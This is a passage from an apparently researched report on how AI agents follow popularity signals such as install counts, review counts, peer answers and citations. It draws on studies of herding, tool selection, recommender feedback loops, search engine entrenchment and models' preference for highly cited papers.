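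The human and agent experiments differ in several ways besides who took part. People listened to music, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs for themselves. Agents read lyrics, had no such choice over sampling, and recommended songs to others, a task in which popularity is arguably more relevant. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation for any gap between the human and agent results. Comparisons between models are safer, because every model had the same task.

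People probably look more influenced by popularity than they were, because they tended to choose songs near the top even when the list was in random order, perhaps to avoid reading all 48 titles. Most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Some of the human herding in the sorted worlds was therefore a preference for whatever came first, and the true gap between agents and people may be larger than measured.

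Each population also consisted of copies of a single model, which were not rewarded for accuracy and could not discuss the songs. A real registry serves agents that run on many models. If those agents' preferences differ, early leads might be less lopsided, but the experiment did not test mixed populations.

### Do more capable models herd less?

With a sorted list, more capable models tended to diverge less. The correlation between capability score and divergence across the 13 models was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always diverged less. With counts in random order, the correlation was −0.55, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Models with higher scores also tend to be larger and newer and to use reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show which of these matters.

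The highest-scoring model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models are now in use. If the trend continues, they should herd less on a task this simple. But we can't safely assume that their charts would also correct themselves, because the charts of the more capable models in the experiment didn't do so reliably.

Another study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite trend. The researchers formed groups of 50 copies of one model and gave each copy one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose again. They did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

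One formula describes nearly all the results. If m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability

P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here h is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. If the model has no leaning, each extra percentage point of support for an option near an even split raises the chance that it is chosen next by β points. A small lead therefore grows when β is above 1. This is the same tipping point as in the earlier model, where an even split becomes unstable once (1 − a)γ is above 1.

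A group can also get stuck on the opinion its members would not choose on their own. According to the formula, when β = 2 this can happen even if each agent in an evenly split group would choose the other opinion up to about 74% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs carried this risk for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The groups needed a lopsided start to get stuck. In the main example, Gemma's groups always moved to the model's preferred opinion when they began evenly divided.

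Within three families of models, the larger version usually followed the majority more strongly, although the difference was large in only one family. This need not contradict the music experiment, where the models that best resisted the counts were reasoning models, because all nine models here ran with little or no reasoning. In the music experiment's one direct comparison of model sizes, the charts of Gemma 3 27B also matched its independent choices less closely than those of the smaller Gemma 3 12B (0.18 against 0.43 with a sorted list). Size alone may make a model more likely to follow the majority, while reasoning helps it rely on its own judgement.

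### When the crowd is wrong about a fact

Songs and opinions have no correct answer, so it is hard to say whether an agent made a mistake by following the crowd. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again.

The researchers compared unanimous groups with a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers after seeing the mixed group and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Correct peers had a smaller effect. Models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers after seeing the mixed group and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

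Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Part of this asymmetry comes from the comparison group, a mixed one in which the right answer already had the most votes. When the group was unanimous, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave up 95.5% of its correct answers if the group was wrong and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones if the group was right. The questions that models first got wrong were probably also harder. Still, models often dropped right answers because others disagreed. This finding matters most for rankings, and it doesn't depend on the comparison.

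When peers were unanimously wrong, asking the models to think step by step reduced the damage from 63.9% to 36.5% in that part of the experiment. But it also made them less willing to accept a correction. So an agent that reasons before choosing a tool might be less influenced by a leaderboard, whether the leaderboard is good or bad.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

The music experiment ran thousands of agents per model to observe a population's behavior. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) instead measured how a single agent responds and calculated the population's behavior from that. Their agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and decided whether to share a political post on a simulated social network. The researchers instructed each agent to try to maximize engagement and told it how many of the accounts it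 followed supported the post.

When an agent followed 10 accounts and saw 2 of them share a post, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. When it followed 100 accounts and saw 20 of them share the post, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The percentage of accounts sharing was the same in both cases, so the model responded to the number as well as the percentage. This may be because 20 supporters are more evidence than 2, and the 80 who hadn't shared the post may not have seen it.

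An agent became more likely than not to share once about 6 of the 20 accounts it followed had done so. With 50 accounts, the number needed was 9 to 15, and with 152 it was 12 to 18, so it rose much more slowly than the number of accounts followed.

To predict a whole cascade, Baumann and Starnini first asked the model 200 times for each combination of m supporters among k accounts, which gave the probability f(m, k) that it shares the post when asked. In the simulation, the agent decides again whenever another account it follows shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m accounts have done so is therefore one minus the probability that it declined every time:

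F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If the first three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 30%, for example, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

The next step adds the network. The calculation starts with the fraction of agents that initially share the post. It estimates how many supporters an agent is likely to see, given its number of contacts, and uses F to find how many agents with that many contacts will share. This gives a higher fraction of sharers, and the calculation repeats with the new fraction until it stops changing. Sometimes a slightly larger starting group makes the post spread to most of the network instead of a small part of it.

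The predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 model-run agents, including the point at which a cascade took off. This match is partly by design, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The errors that appeared when Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts are more informative. The averaged predictions usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, they missed a cascade that reached most of the agents.

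These results come from one small model, one set of instructions and four posts, so the numbers may not apply to other agents. The method could still be useful for a tool directory. A researcher could show agents invented install counts for two tools, record how often they choose the leader, and check whether that rate is at least as high as the leader's share of installs. If it is, the lead will last. The invented counts would have to be realistic, because a model's response to 2 installs out of 10 is weak evidence of how it would respond to 40,000 out of 40,400.

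### Why the traders trusted themselves and the music agents didn't

In the Federal Reserve experiment described earlier, models rarely copied the crowd, even when copying would have been the better choice. In the music experiment, every model followed the counts to some extent. Three differences between the tasks could explain this.

The traders had stronger evidence of their own, because each one knew how accurate its signal was. Apart from the recommendation count, an agent choosing songs had only titles such as "Velvet Web" or "Plastic Moons" and its persona's favourite genres, so the count was probably its most useful information. In cascade theory, people with weaker private signals give more weight to the crowd, so the agents' behaviour is not surprising.

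The trading task also had a right answer, and a wrong trade lost money. No song was objectively correct, so an agent lost nothing by recommending a popular one. But the small models in the multiple-choice experiment gave up correct answers, so having a right answer isn't enough by itself to stop agents from following their peers. The results don't show whether those models switched because they had no stated measure of how reliable their own answers were or because they gave too much weight to six peers who agreed.

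Finally, the music agents could read only four of 48 songs, so they had to choose which ones by title and count before they could judge any of them properly. Each trader considered a single asset and already had all the evidence it would get. This is the only one of the three differences that an experiment has varied separately. Tripling the number of songs that agents could read reduced divergence by about 37%, so the limit matters but leaves most of the effect unexplained. The experiments also used different models and presented other agents' choices differently, with traders seeing a list of trades and music agents seeing running totals.

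A tool directory resembles each of these settings at a different step. An agent searching a leaderboard sees tools sorted by popularity, with their names, short descriptions and install counts. This is close to the music worlds with a sorted list. Tool descriptions are more informative than song titles, so agents may rely on the counts somewhat less, but the directory is thousands of times longer than the song list.

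An agent that opens a skill's files is like a music agent reading lyrics. It can judge the contents, but it still remembers the count. Its situation resembles the trader's only when it runs the tool on a real task, because the tables in an invoice come out either right or wrong. The find-skills instructions never include that step.

Even an agent that tests tools can choose only among those it has found. If it tries the top three from the leaderboard on ten invoices each, it may well discover that the third is better than the first. But it will learn nothing about a better tool in 400th place, and its install will add one to the count of a tool already near the top.

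## How much weight agents give to popularity when choosing tools and products

In the music experiment, agents followed the counts when they knew little else about the songs. Agents choosing tools or products usually have more information, such as the inputs a tool accepts or the price of a watch. The feedback loop matters only if popularity still affects their choices when they have that information. In the best experiment so far, it did, but an option's chance of being chosen rose less than proportionally with its count, and list position often mattered more. However, agents may respond much more strongly to popularity when two options look almost the same.

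### Tools that differ in one field

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools that other developers host. A model choosing among MCP tools sees each tool's name, server name, description and parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one of these four fields at a time. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, such as sending an email, with 50 requests per task.

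The experiment measures the effect of the four fields, which compete with popularity counts in an agent's choice. None of them is a popularity figure, so the experiment can't measure the effect of counts directly.

The schema had the largest effect. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` version 1% to 10% of the time. When that field was named `receiver` instead, they chose that version 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an account number, not an email address. Descriptions that explained the inputs usually helped, and tool names rarely mattered. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever came first in at least 92% of trials.

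Position lost its influence when the task needed a feature that only one tool had. If the user wanted to copy in a second person and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model chose that tool every time.

Among the statistically clear results, the median effect of schemas would shift an even split between two tools to about 98% to 2%. For server names, the split would be about 81% to 19%.

### Review counts in a mock shop

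In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) varied a popularity figure. They built a mock online shop with eight categories, such as toothpaste and fitness watches, and eight real Amazon products in each. An agent saw a screenshot of a category's eight products in two rows of four and bought one.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and review count, and randomly added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". This let them separate the effect of each change from the appeal of the product itself.

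The table shows how each change affects an agent's chance of buying a product it would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The figures for review counts and rows follow from the published coefficients, and Allouah and colleagues reported the others.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
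| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

For all three models, raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star had about the same effect as tripling its number of reviews. The effect of the "Overall Pick" badge varied much more. It was equivalent to multiplying the number of reviews by 3 for GPT-4.1, by 13 for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a platform awards such a badge partly for sales, popularity can therefore affect some models far more through the badge than through the number of reviews.

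The models also favoured different positions on the page. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Sellers' sales would have changed without any change to their products or reviews.

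In a later poster on the project, which includes Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues again report that models prefer products with more reviews.

### From review counts to steepness

These results give a direct estimate of γ, the steepness of agents' response to counts. In Allouah and colleagues' statistical model, a product's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to its score, and the score includes a coefficient times the logarithm of the product's review count. That coefficient is γ, since e^(γ ln n) = n^γ. It was 0.415 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.501 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.739 for GPT-4.1.

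Now suppose GPT-4.1 chooses between two tools, A and B. Assume that they differ only in their counts, that neither has a better position, and that the model treats installs as it treats reviews. Its chance of choosing A is then

P(A) = n_A^γ / (n_A^γ + n_B^γ).

With equal counts, this is 50%. If A has twice B's count, it is 2^0.739 / (2^0.739 + 1), or 62.5%, so doubling the count adds 12.5 percentage points. The calculation also works in reverse, which is useful for experiments that report only how often agents chose each option:

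γ = ln[P(A) / P(B)] / ln(n_A / n_B) = ln(0.625 / 0.375) / ln 2 ≈ 0.74.

Tool A now has two thirds of all installs but gets only 62.5% of new ones, so its share falls. When γ is below 1, a tool's lead over an equally good one shrinks even if every agent looks at the counts. The estimate already averages over choices in which the model ignored the reviews, so it needs no separate adjustment for independent agents.

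Under the same estimates, the better tool in the earlier PDF example catches up much sooner. A has 40,000 installs and B has 400, and 80% of agents would choose B if the counts were equal. With GPT-4.1's γ, A's hundredfold lead multiplies its odds by about 30, and B's better quality divides them by 4, leaving odds of about 7.5 to 1 in A's favor. B therefore gets 12% of new installs while it has 1% of the total, and it catches up when total installs reach about 180,000. With the γ of the other two models, it catches up at around 130,000. In the earlier version, where followers chose in proportion to the counts and only one agent in ten chose independently, B caught up at 650 million.

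This is an extrapolation, since a hundredfold lead is far larger than the changes Allouah and colleagues designed for their shop. It also assumes that agents can see B's quality as easily as its install count.

In a rough comparison with the MCP experiment, an option would need a count 7 to 35 times its competitor's to match the median server-name effect, depending on which model's γ applies. To match the median schema effect, it would need a count about 180 to 10,000 times as high. The models and tasks differ, but a well-designed schema could plausibly outweigh a very large lead in installs.

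### When the leader also gets the best position

The calculation above gives neither tool a better position, but a leaderboard sorted by installs puts the leader first. For GPT-4.1, being in the first column instead of the second multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by about 3. This advantage doesn't shrink as the lead shrinks, so it can keep a better tool in second place even when γ is below 1.

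Suppose A is listed first, with B next to it, and they swap places only if B overtakes A. B then starts with a threefold disadvantage, which it can overcome only if more than about 75% of agents would choose it when counts and positions are equal. If 80% would, B catches up only after more than six million installs. If 70% would, B's share rises to about 27% and stays there.

The result depends on the model and the layout. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the second column to the first, so the same layout would help B. But when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, Claude too favoured the first product.

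The same model can favor opposite positions in different experiments. In Li and colleagues' comparison of order-placing tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always picked the first one. In an exploratory experiment in *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), it picked the first of two tools with identical neutral descriptions only 21% of the time. The difference must come from the task, the instructions or the display. A registry operator therefore can't assume that first place always helps, or that a model's position bias in one setting will hold in another.

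### Two listings that look almost the same

The estimates of γ come from pages where products differed in many ways. Allouah and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the higher-rated product about 71% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 85%. If they had responded to ratings as they did in the main experiment, they would have chosen it about 19% and 25% of the time.

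When nothing else separated the options, a tiny difference in rating therefore counted for far more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* by altering shop pages as agents browsed them. When price and ratings didn't favor any option, simple prompts on the page dominated the agents' choices. The agents also seemed to respond more to which option was ahead than to the size of its lead.

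This could reverse the reassuring conclusion about γ. In Allouah and colleagues' simpler test, the rating affected the log-odds roughly four to six times as much as in the main experiment. If the effect of review counts grew by the same factor, γ would be above 2 for both models, well into the range where small leads grow. The researchers didn't run this test for review counts, so applying the same factor is only a guess. But if an agent always picks the higher count when two listings look alike, its response is in effect infinitely steep.

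Two tools can have nearly identical listings and still differ in quality. For example, one may handle scanned pages better in a way its description leaves out, so an agent that reads only the listings might choose based on install counts.

### What a popularity claim is worth

Sellers can also say in words that a product is popular. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more agents would pay for a product with such a claim. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and number of ratings, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

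The table shows that price premium for headphones.

| Claim in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, the premium jumps between 1,000 and 10,000 customers instead of rising steadily. The claim about 10,000 customers was also the first to include "best-selling", so either the number or the wording could explain the jump. The experiment also can't give a value for γ, because the other product had no customer count.

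The premium of about 1% for "over 1,000 customers" seems to conflict with the mock shop result, where doubling the number of reviews was worth a price increase of 17% to 37%. The difference in task probably explains most of the gap. In the mock shop, an agent might accept a higher price for a product it liked better. In Buecheler and colleagues' experiment, the products were nearly identical, so even a small price difference could determine the choice. When neither of two identical products carried a claim, GPT-4o chose the one priced 10% higher only 1% of the time.

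Tools often have no price to compare, so weak claims can have more influence on the choice. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of tools with equivalent descriptions and added praise to one. Calling a tool "popular" among agent developers raised its share of choices by 18 percentage points for nano and 16 for mini. Superlatives such as "world-class" added 31 and 39 points, and combining four kinds of praise added about 43 for both. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's.

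The combined praise also had an effect in three other subject areas, which Wang had held back until the analysis was finalized. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect in those areas, but the test was too small to rule out moderate effects. The result for "popular" is therefore less certain than the result for the combined praise.

Praise harms users when it leads an agent to choose a tool that can't do the job. In one of Wang's tasks, the agent needed to email 120 people, and one tool allowed 3 recipients while the other allowed 500. Across four tasks with such numerical limits, nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time when that tool had the combined praise. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21% in the two tasks it ran. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

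### Replacing sales text with fields

Wang also tested a remedy in which the registry states capabilities and limits in separate fields, such as "maximum recipients: 500", and hides the provider's sales text from the agent. In this test, the praised tool was again the inadequate one.

| What the agent saw | Nano chose the adequate tool | Mini chose the adequate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text with praise | 49% | 89% |
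| Fields plus praise | 75% | 87% |
| Fields only | 88% | 100% |

Fields helped nano even when the praise remained, but mini improved only when Wang removed the praise. Without praise, nano chose the adequate tool 84% of the time from ordinary text, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. With fields, nano's choices also depended less on the order of the list.

Measures that rely on the agent to give sales text less weight had less consistent effects. In Wang's exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of five models but barely affected DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only Claude.

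The remedy has been tested only on two small models choosing between two tools. It also depends on accurate fields, and Wang didn't test how a registry would verify them. Popularity poses a further problem because an install count is already a structured field. Removing the word "popular" from a description leaves a separate field that reads "40,000 installs" in place.

### Counts that grow from agents' own choices

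In all of these choice experiments, the researchers set the popularity figures and claims in advance, so an agent that bought a watch didn't add to the reviews the next agent saw. The results measure how counts affect choices, but they can't show whether small differences grow over thousands of choices or whether agents would notice that a popular tool was failing.

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) placed 558 agents, all running on a small Qwen model, in a simulation of the Chinese social network Weibo. Agents could read, like, repost or quote posts, and each like or share raised the counts that later agents saw. The researchers varied how many posts an agent saw at once, from about 7 to 33, and what its instructions said about other users' habits.

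In Peng and colleagues' study, agents were much more likely to respond to posts that already had many likes and shares. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of earlier engagement was associated with about 100 times the odds of a response. This figure isn't an estimate of γ, and it probably overstates the influence of the counts because the study did not assign them at random or adjust for how appealing each post was. An appealing post would attract both early and later likes even if nobody could see the counts.

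The instructions also changed how strongly agents responded to popularity. When the instructions didn't describe other users' habits, the link between earlier engagement and a new response was somewhat weaker when agents saw 33 posts than when they saw 7. When the instructions described reposting as typical, the link was much stronger with 33 posts. A longer list doesn't always make agents rely more on popularity, and a sentence about what others usually do may matter as much as the list's length. This is relevant to skills such as find-skills that tell agents how to read install counts.

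Researchers could measure the whole loop by combining the two designs. They could open several copies of Allouah and colleagues' shop with the same products, give one randomly chosen product in each copy a false lead in the displayed count, and let every purchase raise the count that later agents see. Shops with hidden counts would serve as the comparison. The researchers could also vary how similar the products look to test whether γ rises above 1 when an agent has little else to decide by.

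## What recommender and citation studies show about longer loops

Researchers have been simulating whole loops of this kind since the 2000s, though with films and books in place of tools. They study recommender systems, the software that suggests what to watch, read or buy next. A recommender's loop has four steps:

1. The system shows each user a list of suggestions.
2. The user chooses something from the list.
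3. The system records the choice.
4. The system retrains on the longer record and produces new lists.

This loop is fast on a skill leaderboard, where the last step only re-sorts the totals. Language models go through a slow version, because developers train new models on text and code that earlier models helped write.

### Recommenders that learn from choices they caused

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2007) asked whether recommenders help shoppers discover obscure products or just promote bestsellers. They analysed a mathematical model, then ran simulations that combined a model of shoppers' choices with real recommender algorithms. Some common designs made sales less diverse, because a system that learns from sales and ratings can't recommend a product with hardly any of either, even if people would like it.

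Fleder and Hosanagar also showed that each shopper's purchases can become more varied while the market as a whole becomes less so. Suppose ten readers each own two books by a favourite author, and no two share a favourite. A recommender then leads all ten to buy the same thriller by an eleventh author. Every reader now owns books by two authors instead of one, but the eleventh author has a third of all sales, whereas no author previously had more than a tenth. Agents that all find the same unfamiliar tool through a leaderboard are in the same position, since each adds a tool to its own range while their combined use becomes more concentrated.

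*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) examined the effects of repeated retraining by simulating communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. Each user chose one item per round, without repeats, based on how useful they expected it to be and its place in the list. The tenth item in the list had to look about 6.3 times as useful as the first to be chosen over it.

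Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one used item descriptions, one used social connections, one used patterns in past behaviour, one chose at random, and an ideal one ranked items by their true usefulness to each user. They ran two versions of the comparison, each lasting 100 rounds. In one, the systems trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

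The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then compared each score with the score under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

When the system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, their choices kept growing more alike under every system except the random one, with no matching gain in usefulness. The popularity recommender made the community as a whole most uniform. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest match's.

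Retraining may not explain all of the difference, since users in the second version also spent 90 rounds with recommendations instead of 50. The simulated users knew, from private information, an average of 98% of an item's usefulness before choosing it, but the loop still narrowed their choices because list position had so much weight. So even if agents judge tools well, as optimists hope, that may not prevent the same narrowing if they mostly judge the tools a ranking puts in front of them.

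Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, each time adding to the record the films that simulated users accepted. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, moved towards those of the whole population, and the gap between men's and women's recorded tastes shrank.

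This is weaker evidence of runaway popularity than it looks. A simulated user's chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, so no user could skip a popular film because they disliked it. The independent share, a, was zero. The study shows what a loop does when nothing counteracts it, whereas Chaney and colleagues' users had preferences of their own.

Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for how fast the record shifts. If D ratings have an average popularity P, and K new ratings go to films that are more popular by θ on average, the new average is

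P + Kθ / (D + K).

If 1,000 new ratings average 100 points higher than the 99,000 old ones, the overall average rises by one point. A long record therefore slows the drift away from quality, just as it slowed the correction in the earlier calculations.

In both simulations, the system learns what users chose but has no independent measure of whether they chose well. The install event on skills.sh also records a choice without measuring whether it was a good one. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried giving recorded choices different weights to offset the system's influence, and found that this could make both recommendations more useful and users less alike. This weighting requires a record of what the system showed people, which the researchers advise platforms to keep.

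### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

Researchers could test the theory against real traffic in web search. Early Google ranked pages largely by PageRank, which scores a page higher when many pages, especially important ones, link to it. Searchers click on the top results, some searchers later link to the pages they found, and those links raise the pages' scores again.

In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. In their models, a new page takes about 60 times longer to become popular if people rely entirely on search engines than if they wander from link to link.

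Cho and Roy recognised that the link counts alone don't show that search engines were responsible. Popular pages would gain most of the new links even if each page attracted them only in proportion to those it already had. In their data, the group just below the top 20% grew faster relative to its starting total than the top 20% did, which hints that growth at the top was slower than proportional.

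Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested how steeply traffic rises with links. They first worked out what the entrenchment theory predicts:

- A page's position in the ranking is proportional to its PageRank to the power −1.1, so pages with more PageRank are nearer the top.
- The chance of a click is proportional to position to the power −1.6, according to logs of seven million searches on AltaVista, an early search engine.
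- PageRank is roughly proportional to the number of links.

Together, these imply that traffic should rise with links to the power 1.1 × 1.6, or about 1.8. Cho and Roy's own estimates give 2.25. A page with ten times the links should therefore get between 63 and 178 times the traffic, compared with ten times if people only followed links at random.

Fortunato and colleagues compared links and traffic for 28,164 pages. Over much of the range, traffic rose with the number of links to the power of about 0.8, so pages with ten times the links had only about six times the traffic. If new links follow traffic, this exponent plays the same role as the steepness γ, and a value below 1 means leads shrink. Heavily linked pages are probably also better on average, in which case the effect of popularity alone would be even smaller.

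The traffic data came from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar, and a single snapshot can't show what the web would have looked like without search engines. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the steep version of the theory. In both studies, popular pages gain more than unpopular ones. A runaway loop requires them to gain more than their share, and only the second study measured whether they do.

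### Why specific queries weaken the loop

Fortunato and colleagues attribute the low figure to the variety of people's searches. A search returns only the pages that match the query, and these usually don't include the most popular page in the world. The entrenchment theory instead treats the ranking as a single list with that page always on top.

The effect is easy to calculate for a directory of skills. Suppose a query matches a random fraction h of all skills, and the directory sorts the results by number of installs. A matching skill that ranks 700th overall appears first only if none of the 699 more popular skills match, which has probability (1 − h)^699. The table applies this formula to a directory of about 133,000 skills.

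| Share of skills that match | Number of results | Chance that the 700th-ranked skill comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,330 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 133 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 13 | 93% |

When Fortunato and colleagues added the real distribution of result sizes to their model, it closely reproduced the traffic pattern. They mention other possible explanations, such as people being more inclined to link to pages outside the top results.

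Specific queries help specialised tools more than they help good ones. Both PDF tools discussed earlier match "extract tables from a PDF", so A still ranks first because of its installs. B benefits only if both the agent's query and B's description mention scanned pages. Real matches also aren't random, because popular tools are often general and fit many queries.

It isn't clear that agents' queries are varied enough for this. One encouraging sign comes from AI search engines, which often split a question into several narrower queries before searching. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. All six spread their citations more evenly across websites than Google or Bing spread their results, and they favoured less popular sites. Of all the sites in the results,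 37% appeared only in AI answers.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that splitting the questions caused the difference in sources, but they could not confirm this because they analysed only the citations that users see. Only Gemini and Grok, which often cited nothing, showed a statistically significant difference in evenness from both Google and Bing.

Agents that choose tools may show less variety. Thousands of copies of one model, given similar tasks, may write nearly the same query. An agent that follows the find-skills text looks at the leaderboard before it searches, so it has no query yet to narrow the list. Its later keyword search could help, especially if it includes details such as the file type or the language of the documents.

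### Which papers language models suggest

In science, the popularity signal is a paper's citation count, and the loop is slower because the count rises only when someone publishes a new paper that cites it. Two studies by overlapping teams examined what happens when a language model picks the references from memory, without a search tool.

The smaller study, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences. All had appeared online after GPT-4's training cut-off, so the model couldn't have memorised their reference lists. GPT-4 read the opening of each paper, including the abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymised, then suggested a reference for each citation. The papers contained 3,066 references, and the researchers repeated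 the task five times.

About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real publications. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors had chosen. The human references tended to be newer, with less time to collect citations, but the gap remained in every period studied. It also remained when the researchers controlled for title length, number of authors and place of publication. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

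A possible objection is that models recall famous papers more accurately. If GPT-4 invents details whenever it tries to name an obscure paper, its real suggestions will be the famous ones. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), the larger study, addressed part of this objection. The researchers sampled 10,000 papers from 17.5 million in highly ranked journals across the sciences and humanities. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and had it suggest as many references as the paper really had.

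Of about 275,000 references GPT-4o suggested, 43% matched a real publication. These had more citations than even an equally large group made up of each paper's most cited human references. About 90% of the matched suggestions were among the top 10% most cited works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the human references.

So the models favour famous papers even more than human authors do. Their suggestions weren't necessarily bad, because a classic paper can be a good reference, and GPT-4o's suggestions fitted the papers' topics about as well as the references people chose. But they do little to draw attention to neglected work.

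Newer models still favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real references from ten models had median citation counts ranging from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, while the medians for the fields as a whole were 50 to 100. That comparison exaggerates the models' bias, since human authors also cite papers that are better known than average. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) hid citations in existing papers, had models fill them in, and found that the bias depends on the citation's purpose.

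*Citing Less Critically* also found that models soften criticism that a human author might have written. This could weaken self-correction, because a citation count rises by one whether the citing author praises a paper or refutes it. Readers and later language models learn from the sentence around the citation that a popular result failed to hold up.

### Favourites without any counts

The studies by Algaba and colleagues can't show whether models favor papers because they are famous or because they are the kind of paper that becomes famous. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the signs of fame from 120 real papers in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* The papers were all on one machine-learning technique, and each had 50 to 500 citations. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven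 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

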